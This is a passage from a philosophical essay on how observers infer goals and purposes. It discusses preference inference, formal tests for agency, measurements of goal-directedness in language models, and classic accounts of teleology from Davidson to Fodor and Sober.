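The third step is enough to show that we cannot use simplicity to determine whether the guest prefers tea or coffee. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue for the conjecture that the account we would accept is more complex than the odd ones. An acceptable account of a shopper would have to include her biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are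 rational, and some change their minds when an experimenter argues with them. This suggests that we need information beyond the policy to distinguish preferences from mistakes.

Complexity depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the correct account is one character long. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that simple operations, such as reversing a sign, have short programs. That seems fair, since nobody could design a language to favour the correct account without already knowing what it was. They also find that counting a program's running time as part of its complexity does not solve the problem, and they expect that requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complex would let in new odd pairs.

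### What we have to assume

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. We cannot get these assumptions from observation alone, a problem they compare to Hume's claim that we cannot derive what ought to be from what is.

The most common assumption is that people are noisily rational, meaning they choose an action $a$ with a probability proportional to $e^{V(a)}$, where $V(a)$ is its value to them. If tea is worth 2 units more than coffee to the guest, she takes tea about 88 per cent of the time. This assumption rules out the perverse guest, because a higher value always makes a choice more likely.

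Noisy rationality treats mistakes as random, but many are systematic. Someone who has resolved to give up chocolate but buys some whenever she passes the shop will look like someone who just wants chocolate. Some researchers therefore model particular biases, such as giving too much weight to the near future. Others start with a noisily rational planner and let it adapt to the data. These methods can still misidentify what someone wants if she has a bias that they don't allow for.

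People judge one another's wants and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Since the proof applies to people as much as to computers, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share some assumptions that go beyond observed behaviour and a preference for simple explanations.

One might reply that the perverse guest is just the ordinary guest, described confusingly. Similarly, Anders Celsius's original temperature scale put the boiling point of water at 0 and its freezing point at 100, but he didn't disagree with anyone about which was hotter. If wanting something partly consists in tending to go after it, then someone who avoids coffee in every possible situation doesn't want coffee.

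This seems right when the reversal is complete, but many real cases are mixed. Suppose a woman smokes every day, says she wants to stop, and throws a packet away about once a month. She may want to stop but be weak-willed, or she may want to smoke and like to think of herself as someone who is giving up. A friend deciding whether to hide her cigarettes needs to know which is true.

### The probability that something is an agent

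The guest might also have no goal at all. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, propose a way to calculate the probability that a system has one. They use simplified versions of Dennett's physical and intentional stances and leave out the design stance. A "device" is a rule that says directly which output follows from which inputs, and an "agent" is something whose outputs we work out from what it is trying to achieve. The calculation goes as follows:

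1. Record the system's inputs $x$ and outputs $y$.
2. List the possible devices, give each a weight, and work out how probable the outputs are on average. Call this $M_d(y \mid x)$.
3. List the possible goals. For each one, find the best action at every step, and assume that an agent with that goal takes the best action except for some proportion of errors. Average over the goals and the error rates to get $M_g(y \mid x)$.
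4. If agents and devices were equally likely at the start, the probability that the system is an agent is

$$P(\text{agent} \mid x, y) = \frac{M_g(y \mid x)}{M_g(y \mid x) + M_d(y \mid x)}.$$

They tried this on an object moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each possible agent was heading for one balloon. Each possible device chose its next move from its last move and whatever was directly in front of it, which allows about 10¹⁴ rules. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better fit. A difference of 1 means one description makes the path about 2.7 times as probable as the other.

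| Path | As a device | As an agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Takes 66 steps to the blue balloon, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Heads for the magenta balloon, then the green one | 64.49 | 30.30 |
| Makes 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 |

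These results mostly agree with common sense. The direct path to the magenta balloon favours an agent by about 940 to one, and even the slow path to the blue one favours an agent. But the last two rows show how much the results depend on the lists. For the path that changes direction, Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to switch goals. Without that option, the agent's figure rises from 30.30 to 92.14, and the calculation favours a device instead. The random path followed no rule, but the calculation gives it a 92 per cent probability of coming from a device because agent and device are the only options.

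To apply their formulas to the guest, suppose the only possible devices are habits of taking tea some fixed proportion of the time, and the only possible goals are tea and coffee. Ten cups of tea in a row then have a probability of 1/11 whether she is a device, an agent who wants tea, or an agent who wants coffee. This is because the formula treats every error rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, and an agent who wants coffee and always errs will always take tea. So the probability that she is an agent stays at one half however much tea she drinks, and neither goal becomes more likely than the other.

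If we assume instead that agents choose wrongly at most half the time, ten cups favour tea over coffee as her goal by 2,047 to one. This is a very mild normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann had in mind. It still leaves the probability that she is an agent at one half. Similarly, Orseau and colleagues treat the thermostat as a borderline case between agent and device, because "start heating if it is too cold" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple.

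They contrast the thermostat with a falling stone and with AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Saying that the stone wants to reach the ground still leaves us to explain why it follows a parabola, so its path is easier to predict with Newton's laws. One part of AlphaGo, a network that picks moves without searching ahead, is just as reactive as the thermostat, but it takes a long list of numbers to describe how it works and only a few words to say that it wants to win.

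### Checking the mechanism

Instead of comparing predictions, Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, ask whether we can consistently read a system's internal states as beliefs. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a problem in which someone has to act well without seeing the whole situation. Biehl and Virgo assume that we know exactly how the system works inside. We then propose an interpretation, which assigns a belief to each internal state and a goal to the system, and check two things. When an input moves the system from one state to another, the belief must change as Bayes' rule requires. The system's output must also be the best action for that goal, given that belief. If $m$ is the internal state, $\omega(m)$ the output, $\psi(m)$ the belief assigned to that state and $\pi^*$ the best policy for the goal, the second condition is

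$$\omega(m) = \pi^*(\psi(m)).$$

A machine might have a counter that starts at zero, goes up by 1 when the machine detects a click on the left, and goes down by 1 when it detects a click on the right. The machine goes left if the counter is above zero and right otherwise. We could say that the machine wants food, that the food is in one of two boxes, one on each side, and that three clicks in four come from the side with the food. If the food was equally likely to be in either box at the start, Bayes' rule gives odds of $3^n$ that it is on the left when the counter is at $n$. Each click on the left should triple these odds, which is what adding 1 to $n$ does, and going left when the odds are above even is the best way to get the food. This interpretation therefore passes both checks.

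If the counter could not go above 5, the interpretation would fail, because a sixth click on the left should change the belief but would not change the state. Biehl and Virgo accept that their definition excludes systems that only approximate Bayes' rule, which probably include most animals.

Other interpretations of the counter also pass the checks. We could say that only three clicks in five come from the side with the food, which makes the odds $1.5^n$. Or we could say that one box contains a predator, most clicks come from the other box, and the machine wants to avoid the predator. The boxes need not exist, since the checks require the beliefs to be consistent but not true. So even if we knew everything about this mechanism, we couldn't tell whether the machine is looking for food or avoiding danger.

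### An interpretation for everything

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, return to behaviour and look for every set of beliefs and goals that fits it. They describe a system by how it would respond to any sequence of inputs, then pair it with an imagined environment in which a "success" may or may not happen at each step. The environment represents what the system supposedly believes and wants. An attribution is permissible if the system's behaviour gives it the best possible chance of succeeding at least once.

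They prove that every system has at least one permissible attribution, though it may be trivial. For example, if nothing a system does affects its chance of success, then everything it does is optimal. They also prove that a system is deterministic, meaning that it always responds in the same way to the same history, if and only if its behaviour is the only optimal behaviour for some environment. In one such environment, the guest believes that if she ever takes coffee, she will lose all hope of success for good.

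Permissible attributions can differ in more interesting ways. Suppose a system has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding on its first step and moving to place X. Otherwise it fails and moves to place Y. Its next action will succeed if it chooses A in X or B in Y, but it can't tell where it is. Always choosing B guarantees at least one success, while always choosing A gives only a 90 per cent chance of one. So B is the best choice for succeeding at least once, even though the system is probably in X.

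We can explain the choice of B by saying that the system believes it is in Y. McGregor and colleagues call this "value-laden filtering", in which a system updates its beliefs as if it had not yet succeeded. Or we can say that the system believes it is probably in X, but that it can achieve no further success there. The two attributions predict the same action, although they differ about what the system believes and what it can still achieve.

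McGregor, timorl and Virgo call their result about deterministic systems a kind of "no-go theorem", and suggest that it is a challenge for Orseau and colleagues. If every deterministic system perfectly pursues some goal, then behaving as if perfectly pursuing a goal cannot set agents apart. In their second paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), they question whether anyone can distinguish agents from non-agents in this way even in principle.

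The theorem does not refute the calculation, because Orseau and colleagues can give strange goals very low weights. A short list of likely goals would not include "avoid coffee or lose all hope". The difficulty returns if we allow every goal and every device that a computer program could describe, and weight them by simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann's first pair turns any device into an agent that wants only to do what the device does, which adds only a few instructions to the program. Orseau and colleagues point out that the reverse also takes little extra code, because a program that contains a general planner can present any agent as a device. So neither description can beat the other by more than a fixed amount, however long the record is.

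Orseau and colleagues suggest also counting computing time, or using weights that reflect an observer's abilities and background knowledge. This makes the line between agents and devices depend on the observer, which they accept, since they call their probability subjective. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework provides no way to tell which permissible attributions are better, although Dennett thought the intentional stance was much more useful for some systems than for others.

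The answer may lie in limits on memory and computation. For example, a driver needs the second exit on a motorway but can't remember whether she has already passed the first. If she always leaves at an exit, she will take the first, and if she never leaves, she will miss both. Tossing a coin at each exit gives her a one in four chance of taking the second, which is the best she can do. If her memory weren't limited, random driving would never be the only optimal behaviour, whatever her goal.

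The three approaches therefore disagree about what makes something an agent. For Orseau and colleagues, it depends on which description predicts better for a given observer. For Biehl and Virgo, an agent is a system together with a consistent interpretation of its insides, whether or not that interpretation helps anyone predict the system. McGregor and colleagues treat agency as a way of looking at behaviour that is always available. Dennett's lectern, described as wanting to stay at the centre of civilization, would be a poor candidate for agency under the first approach but a permissible one under the third.

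### Measuring goals in language models

Researchers have tried to measure goal-directedness in large language models, which are computer programs trained on text that can carry out written instructions. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, use the word in a special sense, for how far a model uses its abilities to achieve a goal that someone has given it. A model that fails because it is incapable can still be fully goal-directed in this sense. Their measure is

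$$\text{GD} = \frac{\text{actual performance} - \text{random performance}}{\text{performance with full use of its abilities} - \text{random performance}}.$$

Suppose random choices would produce a tower 15 centimetres high on average, a model could build one of 18, and it builds one of 17.1. Its score is 2.1 divided by 3, or 0.7.

In one task set by Everitt and colleagues, a model has to choose two blocks and build the tallest tower it can. The blocks are between 5 and 10 centimetres high. The model can measure them as often as it likes, but each measurement has a typical error of 10 per cent. For a block 8 centimetres high, averaging sixteen measurements reduces the typical error from 0.8 centimetres to 0.2. To find out how well a model can measure, Everitt and colleagues asked it only to estimate the height of one block. They then simulated 10,000 attempts at the tower task by a model that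 made errors as large as those in the estimation task and always chose the two blocks that seemed tallest.

Another task was to divide blocks of known height into two towers as nearly equal as possible. A third required the model to build those towers while the program sometimes replaced its actions with random ones and interrupted it with passages from Wikipedia, each with a probability of 20 per cent. The last task combined all the others. The tests, run in March and April 2025, covered eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, with three, four and five blocks and 30 runs of each task.

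Most of the models did not fully use their abilities. They often took too few measurements when measuring was only the first step in a larger task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a full score. Prompts meant to motivate the models helped only somewhat. Newer models may do better, but the study's design matters more here than how the models ranked.

Everitt and colleagues deal with Armstrong and Mindermann's problem by measuring ability separately, so that they don't have to infer both ability and motivation from the same performance. They have to assume that a model can still use an ability while doing other things. Someone who can hold her breath for a minute and swim a length in 40 seconds may still be unable to swim a length underwater, however hard she tries. They also specify the goal in advance. A model that stops measuring early gets a low score for pursuing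 the tallest tower, but it might get a full score for pursuing a fairly tall tower with little effort. So the measure shows how well behaviour fits one goal, and we need other evidence to determine whether the model has a different one.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no measure of goal-directedness is objective. Its main target is a definition by MacDermott and colleagues, who count a system as directed towards a goal to the extent that we can predict its decisions well by assuming it is trying to achieve that goal. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse looking for cheese in a maze. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that if the maze contains no cheese, no path is better than any other, so a mouse that is searching hard gets the same score as one wandering about. This is close to the problem of the salmon whose stream has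 dried up.

Another question is how finely to describe the goal. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, the protein in it or just to stop being hungry. Adding a second mouse makes the problem harder. If one mouse sees the other move away from the cheese, it has to work out whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. This is again a choice between an unusual goal and a lack of ability.

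Rajcic and Søgaard are not satisfied by looking inside the system either. Xu and Rivera tried to train a classifier to recognize goal-directedness from a model's activations, the numbers inside a network that change as it processes an input. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that different systems may pursue the same goal through very different internal processes. To test this, they trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained other classifiers to identify a network's task from its weights, the numbers set during training. The classifiers did no better than chance.

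This experiment shows less than Rajcic and Søgaard suggest. A network's weights determine how it sorts any new example, so anyone who ran the networks on examples from both tasks could probably tell which was which. The weights therefore almost certainly contained the information, and the classifiers failed to extract it. Rajcic and Søgaard mention that the kind of classifier might explain the failure, but think it more likely that networks don't encode goals directly.

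Their better point is that a mouse looking for cheese may have learned only to look for something yellow, and the yellow things around it are cheese. Nothing inside the mouse would then represent cheese. They also cite El-Gaby and colleagues, who found cells in mouse brains that track the animal's progress through a task without having to represent the task's particular goal.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that these measures describe a relation between a system and the model that somebody uses to study it. That seems true, but it doesn't make the measures subjective. A car's speed is relative to the road or to another car, but once we have said which, its speed is a fact. Similarly, once Everitt and colleagues have chosen a goal and a method of estimating ability, it is a fact that a model scores 0.7. They cannot claim that 0.7 is how goal-directed the model is regardless of those choices.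 Rajcic and Søgaard don't object to using such measures as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions.

### More experiments, more mechanism, or no answer

The natural way to find out why the guest drinks tea is to change her circumstances. The host could serve stale tea or put salt in it. If she switches to coffee, she was not taking tea simply out of habit, much as devaluing the food pellets showed which rats were pressing the lever out of habit. Changing circumstances is a good way to choose between particular hypotheses stated in advance.

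But we can replace each refuted hypothesis with another that fits the new evidence. The guest may have a more complicated habit that includes taking coffee when the tea is salty. Or she may still be perverse, loving salty tea and, as usual, refusing the drink she prefers. Natural selection cannot rule out this kind of reversal, because it acts on what animals do, and an animal that wanted to starve but always did the opposite of what it wanted would eat as well as any other. We can reject these new hypotheses only by assuming they are unlikely, which is reasonable but goes beyond the observations.

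A system's internal workings can reveal a purpose that its behaviour does not. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting as if his were stronger, and she calls his bet rather than folding. She may want his money, or she may be in love with him and want him to win. If she wants the money, her decision procedure estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. If she wants Bob to win, it estimates her chance from his confident behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Alice calls in both cases, but reading her decision procedure would show which outcome she wants.

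This works only if the quantity labelled as her chance of winning really estimates that chance. In a computer program, a helpful programmer may have chosen the label, but a brain has no labels, so we would have to work out what its states represent. The clicking counter example shows that several answers may fit. Looking inside can still rule out some explanations. If Alice's procedure never uses Bob's behaviour, the love story as told is false, however we label the rest.

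The last option is to accept that sometimes there is no answer. The philosopher W. V. Quine argued this about language in *Word and Object* (1960). A linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit", but it might also mean "undetached part of a rabbit" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit", since all of these are present whenever a rabbit is. Asking "Is this the same gavagai as that?" doesn't help, because the linguist can adjust the translation of "same" to fit. Quine concluded that the evidence doesn't determine the translation, and that no further fact does either.

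Dennett extended this to beliefs and desires. He once made a small crossword with two complete solutions that fitted the clues about equally well. If nobody had a solution in mind when writing the clues, it would be silly to ask which one was correct. He also thought such cases must be rare, because every extra clue makes a second solution harder to find. Davidson compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which record the same facts in different numbers. Dennett's view allows greater differences, as in the case of Ella, where two interpretations disagree about what she will do.

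The difference between two attributions of purpose can matter even if they always agree about what something will do, because people use such attributions for more than prediction. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* contrasts preferences with physics in this respect. If a rival to general relativity makes exactly the same predictions, nobody will ever find evidence for one over the other, but it doesn't matter, because both are equally useful for making predictions. With preferences, Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof that, if we don't know what someone wants, any plan we follow on her behalf might turn out at least half as bad for her as the worst mistake we could make.

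When behaviour fits more than one purpose, whether the ambiguity matters depends on what the explanation is for. A shopkeeper can predict how many cigarettes the smoker will buy without knowing whether she is weak-willed or content to smoke, but a friend deciding whether to hide the packet needs to know. Similarly, the host can buy the right amount of tea for the guest under any of the three explanations, but needs to know whether she likes tea or only drinks it when choosing her a present.

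## Must a purposeful thing exist before its purposeful behaviour?

Every explanation of why the guest reached for the tea assumes that she already had a preference, a perverse preference or a habit. The walker also explained the line of stones by inferring something that existed before it and had the crossing as its aim. Some philosophers deny that a purpose requires anything to exist beforehand, but it is often unclear how much they are denying.

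A prior state is an earlier condition that helps to cause the behaviour, such as a thermostat's metal strip being cold enough to close the switch. A prior entity is a thing that already exists before the behaviour, like a salmon before it sets off. A prior representation stands for the outcome before it happens, like a householder's thought of a warm room. Some of these can exist without the others. A marble at the rim of a bowl is an entity and has a state, but nothing about it represents the bottom. A representation can also outlast the person who made it, as when a recipe still represents a cake after the cook who wrote it has died.

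### Reasons as causes

In *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963), Davidson argued that a reason for which someone acted must have caused the action, because a person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, but not for that reason. He took a reason to consist of a "pro attitude", such as a desire, a sense of duty or a passing urge, and a belief that the action would serve it.

Capraru, in *Why are people often rational?*, gives the example of Amelie, who has two reasons to travel to Chicago, to meet Carol and to meet Steve, but goes only to meet Carol. Either reason would make the trip sensible, so what makes it true that she went because of Carol? Davidson answers that, of the two desires, only the desire to meet Carol caused the trip. Many of his contemporaries thought that reasons could not cause anything, and *Reasons, actions, and the will* gives him most of the credit for changing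 this.

Davidson's account requires only a modest prior state. Some critics objected that wants and beliefs are states, and only events can be causes. He replied that a structural defect can cause a bridge to collapse, and that there is usually a suitable event as well. When a driver signals, for example, the event is his noticing that his turn is coming up. He need not have planned to signal or felt any inner push. Davidson even denied that "the intention with which James went to church" refers to a thing or a state. The phrase only helps us redescribe James's going to church in terms of his reason.

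But a matching reason can cause a movement without making it intentional. *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"* (Speaks, 2004) discusses Davidson's later example of a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. This unnerves him so much that he loosens it unintentionally. For the act to be intentional, the want has to cause the movement in the right way, and one suggestion is that the agent must keep guiding a simple movement while making it. If so, part of what makes an act purposeful happens during the act.

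The philosopher Carl Ginet goes further, holding that if Amelie intends, while travelling, to meet Carol by making this trip, then meeting Carol is her reason for the trip, whether or not the intention caused anything. George Wilson and Scott Sehon also answer Davidson without appealing to causes. They say that her trip is directed at meeting Carol and that we cannot reduce this directedness to anything else.

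Capraru thinks these answers meet Davidson's challenge, but asks why people so often do what they have reason to do. Suppose that each weekend Amelie has a reason to visit a particular one of ten cities, but her reasons have no connection with where she goes. If she is equally likely to go to any of them, the chance that she visits the city she has reason to visit six weekends in a row is one in a million. If her reasons cause her trips, six matches in a row are unsurprising.

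Ginet's supporters could say that intentions cause our actions and that we form intentions in the light of our reasons. But if "in the light of" means that the reasons cause the intentions, then reasons still cause actions. Capraru admits that some other state could cause both the reasons and the actions. That state would also come before the actions, so the argument gives good support to the claim that a prior state exists, but none to the claim that people must plan before they act.

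### Mayr's programs

Tadpoles don't have reasons in Davidson's sense, so Mayr needed a different prior state to explain how they develop into frogs. In an interview recorded by Web of Stories, he distinguishes two kinds of process that reach an end. "Teleomatic" processes, such as a dropped stone reaching the floor or red-hot iron cooling to room temperature, happen because of laws that apply to everything. "Teleonomic" processes reach a goal encoded in the organism's genetic program. In a 1961 passage circulated by the email discussion group Darwin-L (1993), he had compared an animal to a computer programmed to respond to its inputs, and called the result "a purely mechanistic purposiveness".

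Mayr's program has to start the process as well as encode its endpoint. He thought negative feedback only made the process more precise. Okasha explains that Mayr distinguished closed programs, whose instructions are fixed, from open ones, which an animal can modify by learning.

Nagel objected that a programmed response such as the knee jerk does not seem to have a goal. His main objection was that nobody can observe these programs, so our judgements about goals must rest on something else. Okasha accepts that this may be true, but replies that how we recognize a goal-directed process differs from what makes it one. For example, people recognized gold by its colour and weight long before they knew about atomic numbers.

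Okasha's own doubt is that genes depend too much on their surroundings to count as a program. In many turtles, for example, the temperature of the egg determines the embryo's sex. We could describe the genes as containing the instruction "if warm, become female", but temperature then has as much to do with the outcome as the genes do. Okasha thinks the comparison with computers gives genes more weight than the environment without justification.

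This objection still allows for a prior state and a prior entity, since the egg, its genes and the warm sand all existed before the adult turtle. The doubt is whether any of them represented the adult turtle. The same doubt applies to the inner representation that Okasha would put in the program's place.

### Ryle's regress

Gilbert Ryle, in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), attacked the idea that acting intelligently always involves doing two things, first thinking about what to do and then doing it. His argument goes as follows:

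1. Suppose an action is intelligent only if the agent first thought intelligently about how to do it.
2. Thinking about how to do something is itself something that people do, and they can do it intelligently or stupidly.
3. So the agent would first have had to think intelligently about how to think about it, and so on without end.

Nobody could finish such a series, but people do act intelligently, so the supposition is false. Ryle's example was a clown who trips and tumbles on purpose. The audience admires the tumbling itself, not some earlier performance in the clown's head.

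Butterfill (2001), in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, describes a more ordinary case. Someone sees that the last bus is about to leave, and runs. She may be trying to reach it before it goes, or hoping that the driver will see her and wait. If she misses it by a long way and we ask her which it was, she may have no answer, because she felt only dismay at the thought of missing it. Her goal was clear, but she had not considered how running would help her achieve it, so representing a goal doesn't require representing a plan.

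Fodor replied to Ryle in 1968 that complicated planning could consist of operations so simple that none of them takes intelligence. A chess program examines thousands of positions before it moves, but each operation is only something like comparing two numbers. This stops the regress, because step 2 of the argument is false of the simplest operations. Ryle is still right that intelligence cannot always come from earlier intelligence, but some intelligent actions may well follow from a plan that nobody is aware of making.

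The regress argument doesn't change the fact that the clown existed, and had practised for years, before he fell over. Ryle himself explained a vain man's boasting by the man's standing tendency to do whatever he thinks will win admiration. That tendency is a state that exists before the boasting, though Ryle did not think of it as a hidden event that sets off the boasting.

### The doer and the deed

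In section 13 of the first essay of *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887), Friedrich Nietzsche argues that people invent a doer and add it to the deed, when "the deed is everything". He describes lambs that resent birds of prey for carrying them off and call them evil, which assumes that a bird of prey could have chosen to behave like a lamb. Nietzsche thinks language encourages this mistake. We say that lightning flashes, as if the lightning were one thing and the flash something it did. People likewise separate a strong man from his strength, and imagine a neutral subject behind it who is free to use it or not.

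A grammatical subject is poor evidence that an action has a doer, but it is no evidence against one either. "It is raining" has a subject although nothing does the raining, while the subject of "The hen laid an egg" is a real hen that laid the egg.

In Nietzsche's lightning example, there is no lightning before the flash, but there is a charged cloud, so the flash has a prior state even though no prior entity does the flashing. The bird of prey, by contrast, existed and was hungry before it took the lamb. Nietzsche's argument is against a chooser inside the bird that is separate from its hunger and talons. The philosopher Robert Pippin reads the passage in roughly this way, as denying that there is a doer *behind* the deed but not that the deed has a doer. Nietzsche also explains the morality of the weak by their desire for revenge, which suggests that he still believed in motives.

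Christine Korsgaard, in *Self-Constitution* (2009), argues that people make themselves into agents by acting. On her view, a movement is a person's action only if it comes from the person as a whole, not just from one of their impulses. People have conflicting impulses, so they have to unify themselves by choosing on principles they can treat as their own.

This suggests another way to think about the smoker who throws a packet away once a month. Her friend wondered whether she really wanted to stop or only liked to think so. Perhaps that wasn't settled beforehand, and she becomes someone who has given up by throwing the packet away and not buying another.

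Korsgaard recognizes that this sounds paradoxical, since it seems that somebody must already exist to do the making. She answers by comparing people with other living things. A giraffe keeps itself in existence by eating leaves, which its body turns into giraffe tissue. It doesn't exist as a finished giraffe before it starts living.

The comparison is a good one, but today's giraffe existed yesterday, when it was also eating. Similarly, a person making a choice was partly made by her earlier choices, and she was born before she made the first of them. Korsgaard's account therefore allows the agent to exist before she acts, as long as we don't suppose that she was already complete. But it limits how we can explain the smoker's action. If her commitment to stopping began when she threw the packet away, it can't have caused her to do so. We would have to cite something earlier, perhaps a bad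 cough.

### A self made of stories

Dennett compared the self to a centre of gravity in *The Self as a Center of Narrative Gravity* (1992). A chair falls over if its centre of gravity is not above the area between its legs. But the centre of gravity is only a mathematical point, and nobody could find it by taking the chair apart. Dennett thinks a self is also an abstraction, fixed by the stories that people tell about themselves and one another.

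Dennett imagines a novel-writing machine whose latest book is the life story of someone called Gilbert. Somebody puts the machine on wheels and gives it a camera, and Gilbert's adventures begin to match what happens to the machine. When it gets locked in a cupboard, it types a request for help. We can make sense of its output by talking about Gilbert, but there is no Gilbert inside who decides what to type. The example removes an inner author, but the machine and the program that produces the story both existed before it, so a prior state and a prior entity remain.

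The comparison with fiction causes trouble if we apply it to purposes. A novelist can decide in a sequel what a character wanted in the first book, but what a real person wants next year cannot have caused what she did today. Capraru also points out that real people can have motives they never reveal, whereas Sherlock Holmes can have a secret motive only if some chapter eventually mentions it.

People also get their own stories wrong. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best. The shoppers tended to choose the pair on the far right, but when asked why, nobody mentioned its position. They explained their choices afterwards and were mistaken, which would be impossible if a person's purpose were simply whatever they said it was.

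Dennett could reply that the best story takes account of everything, including which pair was on the right. But Capraru's question about coincidence applies here too. If people constructed someone's reasons only afterwards, to make sense of what she had already done, it would be hard to see why knowing those reasons helps us predict what she will do next.

### Reasons that nobody had

In 1788 Edward Jenner described how a newly hatched cuckoo gets rid of the other eggs in the nest. The blind, naked chick works its way under an egg, holds it in a hollow in its back, climbs backwards up the side of the nest and tips the egg out. There is a good reason for doing this, since the foster parents will then bring all their food to one chick, but the chick knows nothing about that reason.

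Dennett calls such a reason a "free-floating rationale". It explains why the behaviour exists, although no chick, adult cuckoo or designer ever thought of it. Cuckoo chicks varied in the past, and those that emptied the nest got more food, so more of them survived to pass the behaviour on. The rationale applied long before any biologist wrote it down.

*Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990) compares natural selection to a chisel. The environment removes whatever doesn't fit and, like a chisel, has no idea of the forms that remain. The comparison breaks down because a chisel is guided by a sculptor who has an idea of the statue, and nature has no counterpart to the sculptor.

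A free-floating rationale removes the prior representation of the benefit more thoroughly than any of the other arguments, but other things still exist before the behaviour. The chick exists before it pushes, as did its ancestors, and it inherits a nervous system that makes it push when something touches its back. In the terms used here, the behaviour's function is to secure more food. It may also have a goal, an empty nest, though even that could be an as-if purpose. The benefit is nobody's purpose, so an observer who infers that something wanted the cuckoo to have more food makes a mistake at step 3.

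Some philosophers think that history can determine a person's reasons in a similar way. In Butterfill's example, Ashwin buys Sarah lilies to cheer her up. He might do so because she likes lilies or because she likes being given flowers of any kind. Butterfill calls philosophers Mentalists if they think, as Davidson does, that Ashwin's reason depends on what he had in mind, and Teleologists if they think it depends on how the action works. On Millikan's version of the Teleologist view, Sarah's liking lilies is among his reasons if such gifts succeeded in the past because the recipients liked lilies, and he is buying lilies now because of those successes.

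Both sides agree that beliefs help to cause what Ashwin does and that cheering Sarah up is his own intention. So even if Millikan is right, the history explains only why lilies were suitable, and the purpose is still Ashwin's. The cuckoo chick's history, by contrast, explains its behaviour without giving the chick any such intention.

### Does selecting for something take a mind?

Fodor thought that free-floating rationales were an illusion. He set out his objection in several articles and then in *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010), which he wrote with the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise. Biologists say that natural selection favoured hearts *for* pumping and that the noise is a by-product. But every animal that survived because its heart pumped also had a heart that thumped, so Fodor asked what makes it true that selection was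 for pumping and not for the noise.

Fodor thought that either a mind or laws of selection could distinguish between things that always occur together. A farmer can choose hens for their eggs and not for their brown feathers, even if all the good layers are brown, but natural selection has no mind. Laws of selection, if there were any, would let us work out what would have happened if a heart had pumped without thumping, or thumped without pumping. Fodor thought there were no such laws, because whether a trait helps an animal depends so heavily on everything else about the animal and its surroundings. He concluded that there was often no fact about what selection had favoured a trait for.

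Sober had already given the basis for a reply in 1984, with the example of a child's toy, a closed tube containing balls of several sizes. All the balls of one size are the same colour. Shelves divide the tube, each with smaller holes than the one above. When a child shakes the tube, only the smallest balls reach the bottom, and these are all green. The toy selects green balls, but it selects them for being small, because their size gets them through the holes. A manufacturer designed the toy, but that makes no difference to how it sorts. Waves, which nobody designed, have sorted the pebbles on Chesil Beach in Dorset by size, from pea-sized at one end to fist-sized at the other.

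This answers Fodor's demand for a mind in the case of the heart, since pumping carries oxygen around the body and thumping does not. It also weakens his demand for a law. Davidson pointed out that we can know a hurricane caused a catastrophe without knowing any law about hurricanes and catastrophes. A law may cover the case, but it would be stated using very different concepts. We can likewise know that pumping kept animals alive without knowing a general law about which traits help them survive.

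The reply also works for the cuckoo. For most of its history, nearly everything smooth and round in the nest was an egg, so chicks that removed eggs also removed smooth round things. But a pebble doesn't compete for food, so past chicks ate more because they removed eggs, even if only the feel of something against the chick's back sets off the pushing. Biologists can test this effect by making a cuckoo share its nest with the hosts' chicks and measuring how well it grows.

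Fodor's objection is harder to answer when the two candidates are not separate causes. For example, we can say that selection favoured polar bears' white fur for being white, or for matching the snow. Where there is always snow, being white is how a bear matches its surroundings, so no shelf in Sober's tube could let one through and stop the other. We can imagine white bears in a forest, where their fur would not match, but the actual bears' ancestors did not live in one, and their history does not seem to give us a reason to prefer either description.

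A person's reasons can be more specific than this. In another of Davidson's examples, he flips a switch, turns on the light and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. These are three descriptions of one action, but his wants and beliefs make it true that he did it to turn on the light and not to alert the prowler. Natural selection has nothing equivalent to wants and beliefs, and Dennett accepts that in some cases there is no precise answer about what a trait is for. So an observer can find that a behaviour has a function without supposing that anything had the benefit in mind. But if the difference between two possible purposes had no effect on how past animals fared, she can claim that the behaviour was for one rather than the other only if something could represent the one without the other.

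## Does a purpose need a definite system to belong to?

If something had to represent an outcome before the behaviour began, we should be able to say what represented it. Definitions of purpose usually leave this to whoever applies them. Both Rosenblueth et al. and Dennett start with an object that somebody has already separated from its surroundings, and neither explains how to separate it.

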